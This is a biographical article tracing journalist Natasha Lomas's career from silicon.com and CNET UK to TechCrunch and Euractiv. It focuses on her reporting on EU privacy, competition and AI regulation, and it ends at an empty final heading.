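# Natasha Lomas: career as a technology and regulation reporter in Europe

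## Background and early work in UK technology journalism, to 2012

Natasha Lomas is a British-trained journalist who has covered the technology industry from Europe for about two decades. Her earliest known staff job was at silicon.com, a business technology site. She then reviewed phones for CNET UK and spent more than twelve years at TechCrunch, where she increasingly covered privacy, competition and the regulation of artificial intelligence. In 2025 she became tech editor of Euractiv.

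| Period | Outlet | Post and subjects |
|---|---|---|
| About 2006 to about 2011 (inferred) | silicon.com | Business technology: mobile and wireless, telecoms and networking, IT skills |
| About 2011 to 2012 (inferred) | CNET UK | Smartphone reviews |
| September 2012 to spring 2025 | TechCrunch | Reporter, later senior reporter |
| From 2025 | Euractiv | Tech editor |

TechCrunch is a US technology news site that started in 2005 and became known for covering startups. Euractiv is a Brussels news site on European politics and policy. Much of Lomas's later reporting concerns four EU laws that did not exist when she started out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data. They need a legal ground, such as consent, for using it, and people can ask to see what an organisation holds on them and, in many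 cases, to have it deleted. National data protection authorities enforce it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online platforms handle illegal content and wider risks such as disinformation, with the strictest duties for services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses market power. The European Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", which must then follow fixed rules on how they treat rivals and business users. Booking.com, the travel reservation service, became a gatekeeper in May 2024. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans a few uses of AI, places heavy requirements on others, such as software that screens job applicants, and places few requirements on most of the rest.

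### Education and a likely start date

Lomas has a first-class honours degree in English from Cambridge and an MA in journalism from Goldsmiths College, University of London, according to a July 2024 copy of her TechCrunch author page, *Natasha Lomas*. Her entry in the online staff directory The Org, also titled *Natasha Lomas*, adds a Cambridge MA in English. She may not have studied further for it, since Cambridge BA graduates can take the MA after some years without another exam. Neither page dates the degrees, so the start of her career has to be worked out from her jobs.

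Lomas joined TechCrunch in September 2012. According to TechCrunch, she had previously spent more than five years at silicon.com, followed by "a stint" at CNET UK. She must therefore have started at silicon.com by the summer of 2007, even if the stint lasted only a few weeks. A stint of six months would move that latest start date back to about March 2007, and a stint of a year would move it to about September 2006. Any gap between jobs would move it back further.

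*Natasha Lomas*, a speaker biography from the mobile industry's annual trade show, MWC Barcelona, credits her with "more than two decades" of reporting on digital issues and the tech industry. It lists her as tech editor of Euractiv, so it dates from 2025 at the earliest, which implies that she was reporting by 2005 or 2006. Together with the earlier calculation, this suggests that she joined silicon.com in about 2006. That inference is tentative, because "two decades" may be a round figure and could include work from before silicon.com.

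### silicon.com and its readers

silicon.com was a British site about technology at work. In the summer of 2002 the American publisher CNET Networks (2002) agreed to buy its UK business, and described it as a personalised service of technology news, recruitment and information for "business decision makers". These were people who chose and paid for an organisation's computers, networks and phones. CNET Networks already ran ZDNet sites for IT professionals in Britain, France and Germany. It planned to turn silicon.com into the first English-language site to cover business technology, and nothing else, across Europe.

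*CNET buys Silicon.com* (Otter, 2002) cited a report by The Register, a rival technology site, that most of silicon.com's 53 UK staff would lose their jobs. About 20 people were expected to move to CNET, only three of them journalists, and some of the 20 might not become permanent. Tom Bureau, silicon.com's chief executive, promised that the site would keep its editorial flavour and quality, but The Register doubted that it could avoid becoming a CNET clone. If the cuts went ahead as reported, CNET must have rebuilt much of the reporting staff by the time Lomas arrived some four years later.

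The site kept its separate name and business readership. In April 2005, CNET Networks UK (2005) listed silicon.com, ZDNet UK and Builder UK as its titles for business readers, and was about to launch a consumer site, CNET.co.uk. By then Bureau was running the whole UK company. Three years later the American broadcaster CBS bought CNET Networks, including its British sites, as Patrick reported in *US broadcaster CBS buys CNet Networks* (2008). On the dates worked out above, Lomas was on the staff at the time.

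The fullest description of silicon.com's audience in the CBS years comes from its press release *siliconcom unveils new look site*. The release is dated 15 December without a year, but it mentions CBS, so it is from 2008 or later, quite possibly when Lomas worked there. The site's core readers were IT directors and chief information officers. The redesign added sections for chief executives, finance directors and other senior managers because the editor, Steve Ranger, thought technology decisions had become central to company strategy. Reader research had also found that these readers wanted to use the site while travelling, so silicon.com promised a phone version for the following month. Because the release is publicity, it is better evidence of the readers silicon.com wanted than of those it had. It gives an audience figure of more than nine million people a month, but that covers all CBS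 sites in the UK, including those for games and television.

For this readership Lomas concentrated on mobile and wireless, telecoms and networking, and IT skills (broadly, whether employers can find and train the technical staff they need). The mobile beat was busy, as the iPhone came out in 2007 and the first Android phone in 2008, and companies had to decide what to do about employees who wanted to use them for work. TechCrunch's summary of these years doesn't mention privacy or competition law, her main subjects later on, but it lists only three broad beats, so she may still have written individual stories about either.

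silicon.com has since disappeared as a separate title. It became part of TechRepublic, a US trade site for IT professionals that CNET Networks had bought in 2001, so the merger brought together two sites with the same parent company. The date is uncertain. It had happened by mid-2016, when an older version of her author page, also titled TechCrunch's *Natasha Lomas*, had silicon.com as "now folded into TechRepublic.com". The same passage has Lomas "arriving" from CNET UK, which reads like something TechCrunch wrote when it hired her, and in that case the merger goes back to 2012 or earlier. (The University of North Texas library keeps this copy under a 2012 address. The articles listed on it are from the summer of 2016, among them one on British startups' reaction to the Brexit vote, so it is no guide to her first TechCrunch stories.) The present-day Silicon UK is a different publication,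 which used to be called TechWeekEurope.

### CNET UK and freelance work

Lomas next worked at CNET UK, where she covered a similar subject, very probably for the same company. CNET Networks had been preparing CNET UK as a consumer site in 2005, and in the CBS years CBS Interactive UK published both it and silicon.com. Her readers changed from people making decisions about mobile technology for organisations to consumers choosing which phone to buy. Her move to TechCrunch in September 2012 was the first change of publisher among the staff jobs her profiles list.

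She also freelanced for the Guardian and the BBC. The 2016 version of her TechCrunch page mentions both alongside the jobs she held before joining, so she probably did at least some of this work before 2012. MWC Barcelona also lists The New World, but neither version of the TechCrunch page mentions it, so that work is more likely to be recent.

Few traces of Lomas's early articles are easy to find, and nothing under her name from before September 2012 turns up readily on TechRepublic, ZDNET, CNET or the Guardian's site. Some may well survive, since old stories often lose their bylines or web addresses when a publisher merges its sites. For now, the account of her early career rests on a few short biographies, most of them presumably written by Lomas or her employers. They are decent evidence of where she worked and what she covered, but they don't show whom she interviewed or how she handled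 a story.

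## From startups and gadgets to privacy and competition at TechCrunch, 2012 to 2022

The earliest good sample of Lomas's work at TechCrunch comes from almost four years after she joined. A 2016 copy of her TechCrunch author page lists her twenty latest articles, each with its opening lines. The articles are undated, but they cover events from about the Brexit vote of 23 June to about 5 July. A similar list, *The Latest from Natasha Lomas*, copied on 6 October 2021, also has twenty articles and goes back to about 22 September, when the UK government published its AI strategy. She was therefore filing about ten stories a week in both periods.

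| Subject | June to July 2016 | September to October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding rounds | 5 | 4 |
| Apps, gadgets and other products | 7 | 4 |
| Law, regulation, privacy, tax and the conduct of large platforms | 6 | 12 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |

Lomas's coverage of startup funding hardly changed, but she wrote less about apps and gadgets. In 2016 these had included Wydr, an app that let people swipe through paintings as if they were on Tinder, and a tracker phone for young children. In 2021 her story on an MEP's call to regulate Facebook's business model appeared between one on a weight-loss programme for people with type 2 diabetes and one on a $5.8 million funding round for a Berlin maker of thermoplastics.

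The kind of legal story she covered also changed. Several of the six from 2016 were about what governments wanted from technology companies and their users. A Brazilian court froze about $6 million of Facebook's money in a dispute over encrypted WhatsApp data. A member of the House of Lords who had been a senior London police officer warned about a surveillance bill that would make internet providers keep a year's records of the sites people visited. Silent Circle, which made encrypted messaging apps, withdrew its "warrant canary", a standing notice that a company has received no secret demand for data. Users may take the withdrawal as a sign that a demand has arrived, but Silent Circle called it a business decision. The other three were a tax raid on Google's Madrid offices, a UN vote on online speech and a health data story about DeepMind. By 2021 she was writing mostly about regulators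 and large platforms, with stories on an EU code on disinformation, possible EU rules for holiday lets and a common phone charger. Three stories were about competition, which had not come up in the earlier list.

Twenty articles is a small sample, and two fortnights are weak evidence for a decade. If her mix of subjects had not changed, chance would still produce a gap as wide as six against twelve about one time in nine. One big story can also account for several articles. Three of the twelve in 2021 came out of the leak of Facebook's internal research or followed it closely, and two concerned the UK's AI strategy, so counting by event reduces the twelve to nine. The categories are also open to interpretation. One of the 2016 funding rounds went to Digi.me, which promised people control over their own data, and another reader might well count that as a privacy story.

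### DeepMind and the health service

In July 2016 Lomas reported that DeepMind, the London AI company Google bought in 2014, would do research with Moorfields Eye Hospital, part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). DeepMind (2016) traced the idea to Pearse Keane, a consultant at the hospital, who had asked for help with two causes of sight loss, diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration. (The announcement came on 5 July, but the company's page is now dated 7 May, probably because 5/7 was read in the American order.) Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, put the data at one million eye scans, which DeepMind received anonymised and with research approval, but they objected that the terms were secret as of October 2016 and that DeepMind would keep the algorithms it trained.

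DeepMind called this its first medical research project with an NHS trust, while Lomas described it as the company's second publicly confirmed venture with the NHS. Both were right, because DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had presented their earlier project as patient care rather than research. Lomas had been writing about that earlier project since at least May.

Under an agreement from September 2015, the Royal Free sent identifiable patient records to servers run for DeepMind, which was building Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. The records covered every admission, discharge and transfer since 2010, and five years of blood tests. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), put the number of patients at 1.6 million. Nobody had asked the patients or told them. British rules let a hospital share records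 without explicit consent for "direct care", which means sharing them with people who are treating the patient. But the Royal Free said kidney injury affects about one in six inpatients, so Powles and Hodson argued that up to five-sixths of the people in the data might have no direct care relationship with DeepMind.

New Scientist, not Lomas, broke this story, in a report by the same Hal Hodson on 29 April 2016. The report revealed that the data would include HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions, according to *Private by default*, a later legal study. Much of what Lomas added came from regulators. Powles and Hodson cite four of her articles, each for particular facts, which shows what she contributed.

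Her 18 May article covered DeepMind's talks with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. Powles and Hodson rely on it to show that the parties had consulted none of the relevant public bodies before the transfer and had begun live tests of Streams without registering it as a device. They also cite her 20 July story about the pause in using the app while DeepMind dealt with that registration. Her August article covered an inquiry by the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health records, into whether "direct care" was a good enough justification. The material on the MHRA looks like her own reporting, since Hodson had plenty of first-hand documents by then and probably wouldn't have relied on a competitor for facts he already had.

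The fourth article, from 8 June, described a memorandum between DeepMind and the Royal Free. New Scientist had obtained it through a freedom of information request, according to Business Insider's *Google hopes to apply machine learning to NHS data within 5 years*. The memorandum was not legally binding, but it covered far more than kidney care. The partners had discussed predicting which patients would deteriorate or die, managing beds, deploying junior doctors and reading heart traces during labour. Lomas's headline presented this as a five-year plan to bring AI to healthcare.

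DeepMind and the hospital consistently said that they were using the records only for the kidney app, which contained no AI "for the moment", and would never link the records to Google accounts. But the original agreement allowed diagnosis and decision support across a range of organs and had no clause against AI.

In August 2017 TechCrunch published DeepMind's original plans for the project. The medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, which had complained to the ICO about the deal, credits the site with this and reads the plans as proof that DeepMind had intended to feed patients' data to an AI for research. medConfidential doesn't name the reporter in its chronology, but Lomas, who had covered the affair for fifteen months, is the most likely author. If the story was hers, it was probably her most important find on the subject. The plans concern what DeepMind wanted to do in 2015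 and aren't evidence that it ever trained an AI on the records.

Other outlets broke some of the major stories. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) credits Sky News with first revealing the National Data Guardian's critical letter to the hospital. In July 2017 the ICO found that the Royal Free had not complied with data protection law. DeepMind replied that the hospital had already fixed many of the problems, and that the ICO had accepted that DeepMind was only a "data processor" acting on instructions. That role mattered because the law puts the main responsibility on whoever decides how and why to use the data, and Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was arguably doing so jointly with the hospital.

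Fiona Caldicott gave her final view as National Data Guardian in August 2019, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*. She thought the testing was well-intentioned but its legal basis was wrong, because patients would not reasonably have expected it. Lomas was still following the affair in autumn 2021, when a law firm brought a class-action-style claim over the data. A class action over the same records failed in 2023, when the High Court held that the patients had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy. That ruling is not easy to reconcile with Caldicott's view, even allowing for the different legal setting.

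### The GDPR and Facebook

Lomas wrote articles explaining the GDPR around May 2018, when it began to apply. Many of her readers were founders who had to comply with it. In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Lomas wrote about Facebook's data practices repeatedly over the following years.

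On the GDPR's first day, noyb, the Vienna privacy group that Max Schrems founded, complained about Google and Facebook. According to Fortune (2018), noyb argued that consent counts only if people give it freely, and that a company can't make it a condition of using the service. Schrems said Facebook had blocked the accounts of users who did not agree, so their only alternative to agreeing was to delete the account. Both companies said they had worked to meet the new law's requirements.

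Because Facebook has its European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles most such complaints about it, and by November 2021 noyb was in open conflict with the DPC. According to *Europe digital rights group sues Ireland data regulator for corruption* (2021), from the legal news service JURIST, the DPC would hear noyb only if the group signed a confidentiality agreement. Schrems called this "procedural coercion" for Facebook's benefit. The DPC told TechCrunch that confidentiality was necessary for a fair procedure under the GDPR, Irish data protection law and the constitution. JURIST cites TechCrunch for this response without naming the reporter who obtained it, but the subject was squarely in Lomas's area.

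She also followed complaints against online advertising. They mainly concerned real-time bidding, which auctions the advertising space on a web page while the page loads. To attract bids, the system sends details about the visitor, such as location, device and the page they are reading, to many companies, although only one wins the auction. In September 2018 Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and Michael Veale of University College London complained to the British and Irish regulators. They argued that nobody can keep personal data secure after broadcasting it so widely. Google answered that its policies forbade advertisers from targeting people by sensitive traits such as health or race. That doesn't quite address the objection, which was about who receives the data. Brave also had a commercial interest in the complaint, since it promotes its browser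 as a way to block trackers. Lomas covered Brave as a startup too, and her 2021 list includes the launch of its video-calling tool.

Her privacy coverage went beyond the large platforms. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) included her story on the ICO's data audit of the UK's political parties in its article summaries, alongside work from the New York Times and MIT Technology Review. Parties use personal data much as advertisers do, to decide whom to approach and with what message.

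### Clearview, consumer groups and Google's cookies

Two stories from spring 2022 were about whether anyone could enforce the rules. On 28 April the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case that the federation of German consumer organisations had brought against Meta, Facebook's parent company. The dispute was over free games in Facebook's App Center, where pressing "play" also let the game's maker collect the user's data. Meta argued that the federation had no standing to sue. The court held that national law may let a consumer group bring such a case without a mandate from any particular user. Consumer groups could therefore sue without waiting for slow regulators, but only in countries whose law provides for such suits.

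Lomas then covered the UK's fine for Clearview AI, an American company that collects pictures of faces from the web and social media and sells a tool for searching them. The ICO (2022) set the fine at £7,552,800 after a joint investigation with its Australian counterpart, and ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview replied that it did no business in Britain and that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it. A tribunal accepted the jurisdiction argument and overturned the fine in October 2023, but the ICO won its appeal on the point in October 2025.

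Competition and privacy conflicted in one of the stories on her 2021 list. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between sites, from its Chrome browser and replace them with its own Privacy Sandbox technologies. Google presented this as a gain for privacy, but a coalition led by British marketing companies told the European Commission that it was an antitrust problem, because rivals would lose data while Google kept its own. Lomas described the complaint as a further step in the coalition's lobbying, reminding readers that the complainants made their money from tracking. The complaint wasn't frivolous, though, since the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, was already investigating. Google gave up the plan to remove the cookies in 2024.

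### Sources and voice

The opening lines of the 2016 articles suggest how she gathered material. She based funding stories on company announcements, often adding an interview. Julian Ranger of Digi.me told her how hard it was to get noticed in a crowded privacy market, and Jeremy Allaire of the payments company Circle explained why he would not compete with China's payment apps in China. For the Brexit story, TechCrunch contacted startups on the morning of the result and found many of them in emergency meetings. The story on the tax raid in Madrid used the phrase "TechCrunch understands", which normally means a source the site won't name, and acknowledged that Reuters and the Spanish press also had the story. Her report that Facebook's money had been frozen in Brazil drew on the local news service G1, which she credited.

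For policy stories, TechCrunch also consulted specialists outside the companies. Heather Burns, who works on technology policy, spoke to the site in 2020 when Google moved its British users' accounts out of the EU's jurisdiction. Burns doesn't name the reporter. Such specialists are useful because regulators and companies tend to answer in prepared statements, but those who talk to the press usually have their own positions. Burns, for example, has written critically about British data policy.

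Readers can recognize Lomas's signed analysis as argument, but her news stories also contain opinions. In her report on Digi.me's funding round, she wrote that "you really have to hope" the team would make themselves heard. She opened a piece on Articoolo, a program that writes articles, with a complaint about the flood of cheap content online. In 2021 she put "Seeking to respin Instagram's toxicity for teens" in the headline of a news story about research slides that Facebook had just published. The Wall Street Journal had already reported on the slides, and Facebook released them with notes disputing the newspaper's interpretation.

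## AI policy and the new EU platform laws, 2023 to 2025

### The AI Act

Lomas began reporting on the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A week before the European Commission presented its proposal, she wrote about a leaked draft, which Politico had reported first. She led with the fines, which could reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, the same maximum as in the GDPR. In the official version of 21 April, the maximum was 6%.

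The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) already used the final law's four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. In her article that day, Lomas explained what these would mean in practice. Social scoring, for example, counted as unacceptable. Makers of high-risk systems would have duties before and after putting them on sale, and companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. She pointed out that the law, like the GDPR, would apply to any company selling into the EU, and quoted the two commissioners in charge, Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton. The main dispute was over live facial recognition by police in public places. The proposal prohibited it with exceptions, such as searching for a missing child, which campaigners thought were too wide.

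Little of this was new to Lomas, who had spent years covering the GDPR and companies such as Clearview AI. ChatGPT then greatly expanded the subject. The 2021 draft law sorted AI by its use, an approach that is hard to apply to models people can use for almost anything, and it contained little about such models. The boom in generative AI sent officials "scrambling" to update the draft, according to Michigan Public (2023). In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of foundation models, which are large models that other developers can adapt to many tasks, but several governments, led by France and Germany, resisted.

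In mid-November 2023 Lomas reported that the negotiations were in trouble. Her main source was Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP co-leading the Parliament's side, who spoke at an event run by digital rights groups. She also covered the position of Mistral, a Paris startup that builds foundation models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the AI Act was a product safety law and should therefore regulate finished products, not the models underneath them. Mistral stood to gain from such a rule. The counterargument is that putting all the duties on app makers would leave them with the party least able to carry them out, because a small company building on someone else's model can't inspect the training data or repair the model's faults.

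The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December. According to EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), the exceptions for police and national security had been one of the issues holding up the talks. In her report that night, Lomas described the agreed bans, including those on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and reading employees' emotions at work. Police could still use live facial recognition, but only for certain serious crimes and with a judge's prior approval. All makers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and makers of the most powerful ones would also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. She warned that the full text was still some weeks away.

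Lomas quoted the negotiators and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition. EDRi acknowledged some gains for human rights but thought the deal fell well short of what Europe needed. Industry was unhappy too. Daniel Friedlaender of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, complained that crucial details were still missing, Michigan Public reported. His complaint was fair, since the text of the deal had not been published.

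On 12 July 2024 Lomas reported that the final text of the AI Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, which set the law's deadlines. Engadget's *The EU will start enforcing its new AI regulations on August 1* credited TechCrunch with the news. Engadget's headline was misleading, because the law entered into force on 1 August but its bans did not apply until February 2025. Lomas's article focused on this staggered timetable. Rules for general-purpose models would follow in August 2025 and most of the rest a year later, while some high-risk systems had until 2027.

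She also covered a dispute over the codes of practice, which would set out how model makers could meet their duties. Euractiv had reported that the Commission was looking for consultancy firms to help draft them, and civil society groups feared that AI companies would shape their own rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since moved the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). It has also eased requirements for some businesses and banned further practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

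### ChatGPT and data protection

While the AI Act was still a draft, the GDPR already applied to chatbots. On 31 March 2023 Lomas reported that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante doubted that OpenAI had a legal ground for training its models on personal data. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false information about people and had no check to keep children out. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

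Lomas continued to follow the case. In April the Garante told OpenAI that, to return, it had to explain its use of data, give people a way to object to it, and add an age check. The company also had to rely on either consent or "legitimate interests" as its legal ground for training. Legitimate interests lets a company use people's data without asking if its reasons outweigh the effect on them. OpenAI added notices and controls, and ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of the month. The Garante kept investigating, and in January 2024 it notified OpenAI of suspected breaches.

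A second group of stories concerned accuracy. The GDPR gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, which is fairly simple when the data is in a database. A language model generates its answers from patterns learned in training, so there may be no single entry to fix. In August 2023 Lomas reported on a complaint in Poland by Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher. He had found mistakes in a biography of him that ChatGPT produced, and had been unable to get OpenAI to correct them. In April 2024 she covered a complaint by noyb on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block certain outputs but not correct the underlying data.

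The complaint Lomas covered in March 2025 concerned a more serious error than a wrong birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The invented story included some true details, such as his home town. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce such errors and that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, to which it had since added web search. Search may well make the error less likely, but Noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model and that telling users to check the answers doesn't excuse a company from the law.

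These cases moved slowly. In May 2024 Lomas reported on the preliminary findings of a task force that Europe's data protection authorities had set up to coordinate their work on ChatGPT. The task force did not decide whether OpenAI had a valid legal ground for training on data scraped from the web, the issue on which everything else depended. It concluded that OpenAI could not use its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to users.

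Social media companies had the same legal problem when they trained AI on their users' posts. In August 2024 Lomas covered noyb's complaints in nine countries against X, formerly Twitter, which had used Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok without asking them first. The Irish DPC had already taken X to court and got it to promise to suspend the practice, but noyb thought the regulator had avoided the main issue of whether X needed users' consent.

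### Competition, search and copyright

Lomas's competition stories were about whether the companies that already dominated phones, search and cloud computing would also dominate AI. In April 2024 she reported a warning from Sarah Cardell, chief executive of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments connecting Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia to developers of foundation models. Cardell worried that these companies could limit rivals' access to chips, data and computing power, or steer their existing customers towards their own AI. Partnerships could also give an established company influence over a potential challenger without a formal takeover.

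The opposing argument is that developers need enormous amounts of money and computing power, and that some could not compete at all without the large companies. The CMA's decisions give this some support. It looked at several deals, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and blocked none. In most cases it found that the deal did not meet the legal test for a merger inquiry. That finding is about jurisdiction, so it doesn't show that Cardell's worry about the market was wrong.

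The DSA gave the EU another way to regulate AI. Lawmakers had written it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, and it became law a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. But Bing was large enough to fall under the DSA's strictest rules, so when Microsoft added generative AI to the search engine, it had to assess the risks of those features. In May 2024 Lomas reported that the Commission had warned Microsoft for not providing information about them. European elections were three weeks away, and the Commission was worried about chatbots inventing facts about candidates and about tools that could produce deepfakes. The Commission had not found that Bing's AI had misled any voters, but it could fine Microsoft up to 1% of its annual turnover for not supplying the information.

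In September 2024 Lomas covered the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the AI Act before its deadlines. Signatories promised to work towards compliance, identify which of their systems might count as high-risk and teach their staff about AI. More than 100 companies joined, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but Apple and Meta did not. According to Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact*, Meta told Euractiv that it might join later. Apple and Meta would have to follow the AI Act whether or not they signed.

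Lomas also covered the consultation on copyright and AI training that the UK government opened in December 2024. The government proposed to let developers train on copyrighted work they could lawfully access, unless the owner had opted out, and to make them disclose more about what they used. Ministers argued that legal uncertainty was holding back AI companies and the creative industries. Many artists and publishers objected that an opt-out left them responsible for protecting their work. A photographer, for instance, can put a notice on her own website but has little control over copies of her pictures elsewhere.

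### Platforms, private messages and startups

Lomas continued to cover other areas of regulation alongside AI. She reported on the Commission's DSA case against X, including its preliminary view in July 2024 that the blue check mark deceived users because anyone could buy one. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, after she had left TechCrunch. She also reported on the Commission's questions to Shein and Temu, two online shops with Chinese roots, about illegal products and manipulative design. She covered a DMA investigation into Apple's new fee for developers, which was 50 cents a year for each installation of an app after the first million. Apple had to let developers in the EU sell apps outside its own store, and critics saw the fee as a way to discourage them from doing so. Apple maintained that more than 99% of developers would pay it the same or less under the new terms.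 Lomas also continued to write about startups and their funding rounds.

Lomas closely followed an EU plan, first proposed in 2022, to make messaging services search for child abuse material. On an encrypted service only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the app would have to scan it on the user's phone before encrypting it. In October 2023 Lomas reported on a seminar at which lawyers and security researchers warned that this would amount to mass surveillance of people under no suspicion. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner behind the plan, argued that voluntary scanning left too many children unprotected, and that a court or an independent authority would have to approve each order. Lomas also followed noyb's complaint about ads the Commission had run on X to promote the plan. The campaign had targeted people based on their political and religious interests, and in December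 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found it unlawful.

### Her opinions on AI companies and AI safety

Lomas stated her own views most clearly in two articles from 2023. On 30 May she wrote about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were among the signatories. The article ran as news, but much of it was argument. Lomas thought that talk of doomsday drew attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing, such as using copyrighted work without payment, scraping personal data and building systems that discriminate. She added that the companies had a commercial reason to direct regulators towards a distant future and away from market power in the present.

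Her point about motive is plausible for Altman and Hassabis but not for all the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio was a university professor. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, answered this kind of criticism by saying that societies can deal with several risks at once. Events in Europe that spring supported his view, at least for a while. The Garante had acted against ChatGPT two months before the statement, and the Parliament added its duties for foundation models two weeks after it.

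On 12 June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the UK early access to their models for safety research. In her article that day, Lomas warned of "industry capture", arguing that if companies could choose what to show researchers, they would be well placed to influence any rules that followed. She wanted the government to bring in independent researchers, civil society and the groups most likely to suffer from automated decisions. The practical case for Sunak's arrangement is that nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's help, and Britain had no law to compel that help.

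In July she reported on criticism of the government by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body. The institute thought that Britain could not credibly lead on AI safety while weakening data protection law at home and leaving some uses of AI without a proper regulator. Her article is not evidence that she shared these conclusions, although they overlap with what she had written in June.

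The government then set up its AI Safety Institute and hosted an international summit that year. It still did not regulate the development of the most advanced models, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the research organisation GovAI. This left the testing dependent on the companies' goodwill, as Lomas had feared. The lack of regulation does not prove that the companies captured the policy, because Britain had already chosen a light-touch approach by 2022, before any of them promised access.

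## Leaving TechCrunch and joining Euractiv, 2025 and 2026

Lomas left TechCrunch in April 2025, a few weeks after Yahoo sold the site to Regent LP, an American private equity firm. By early June she was tech editor of Euractiv.

### The sale and the loss of the European staff

TechCrunch had already changed owners while Lomas worked there. AOL owned it when she joined in 2012. The site later passed to the telecoms company Verizon and then, in 2021, to the private equity firm Apollo, which put it into a company called Yahoo Inc. TechCrunch kept reporting from Europe throughout.

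Regent bought TechCrunch in March 2025 for an undisclosed price. Announcing the sale on the site, Connie Loizos told readers that "the same team of expert journalists" would carry on. This proved wrong for Europe within weeks. About ten people lost their jobs, according to Waugh (2025) in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*. That figure is an estimate and may be a maximum, since the article later says "up to ten".

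Press coverage named six of them: Lomas; Mike Butcher, the editor-at-large, who had once been TechCrunch's only employee in Europe; Ingrid Lunden, who ran international coverage; Romain Dillet in Paris; Paul Sawers in London; and Carly Page, who covered cybersecurity. Lomas, Lunden and Dillet had all started in 2012, when, as Lunden recalled, the site was a tiny team that many people had written off. Lunden and Dillet had written about 10,000 articles for it between them.

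The departing staff gave different accounts of who had cut the jobs. Dillet (2025) wrote in *Leaving TechCrunch* that Regent had bought the site and laid off most of the international team because it thought international startup coverage wasn't essential. Butcher wrote that Regent had acquired TechCrunch "and its staff in the US", and that he and his European colleagues had unexpectedly become redundant during the process. If Butcher was right, the Europeans' last employer may have been Yahoo, not Regent. He added that he was not speaking for either company.

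Butcher did not name Lomas, though his phrase "my colleagues in Europe" would ordinarily include her. Page announced that she had been made redundant, and Dillet wrote that he had not left on his own terms. Lomas gave no reason in her farewell statement. The timing suggests that her departure was connected with the sale, but its terms are not public.

### Dating her departure

Her latest TechCrunch article with a firm date is *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations*, published on 19 March 2025, about a Norwegian whom the chatbot had falsely described as a child murderer. It is probably not her last, since she was a prolific reporter and stayed into April.

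The British business site BusinessCloud reported that Lomas had left in April after more than 12 years. Silicon Canals, a startup news site, wrote on 2 June that she had announced her exit a month earlier and had since joined Euractiv. The same day, Sifted's *TechCrunch rocks industry with European shutdown* (2025) put her departure "in recent weeks", which is consistent with both reports. She most likely stopped work in April and announced her exit around the start of May. Lunden also waited to announce her departure, posting in mid-May that her last day had been 30 April.

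Lomas seems to have been one of the first to announce her departure. Dillet followed in the last week of May. Butcher had not announced his when Sifted first published its story, although his TechCrunch biography already described him as a former editor-at-large. He confirmed his exit later that day, and *TechCrunch shuts European operations* (Roush, 2025) quotes a version of the story that includes the confirmation. Because the announcements came one at a time, the trade press did not report until June that TechCrunch had closed its European operation.

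### Her farewell statement

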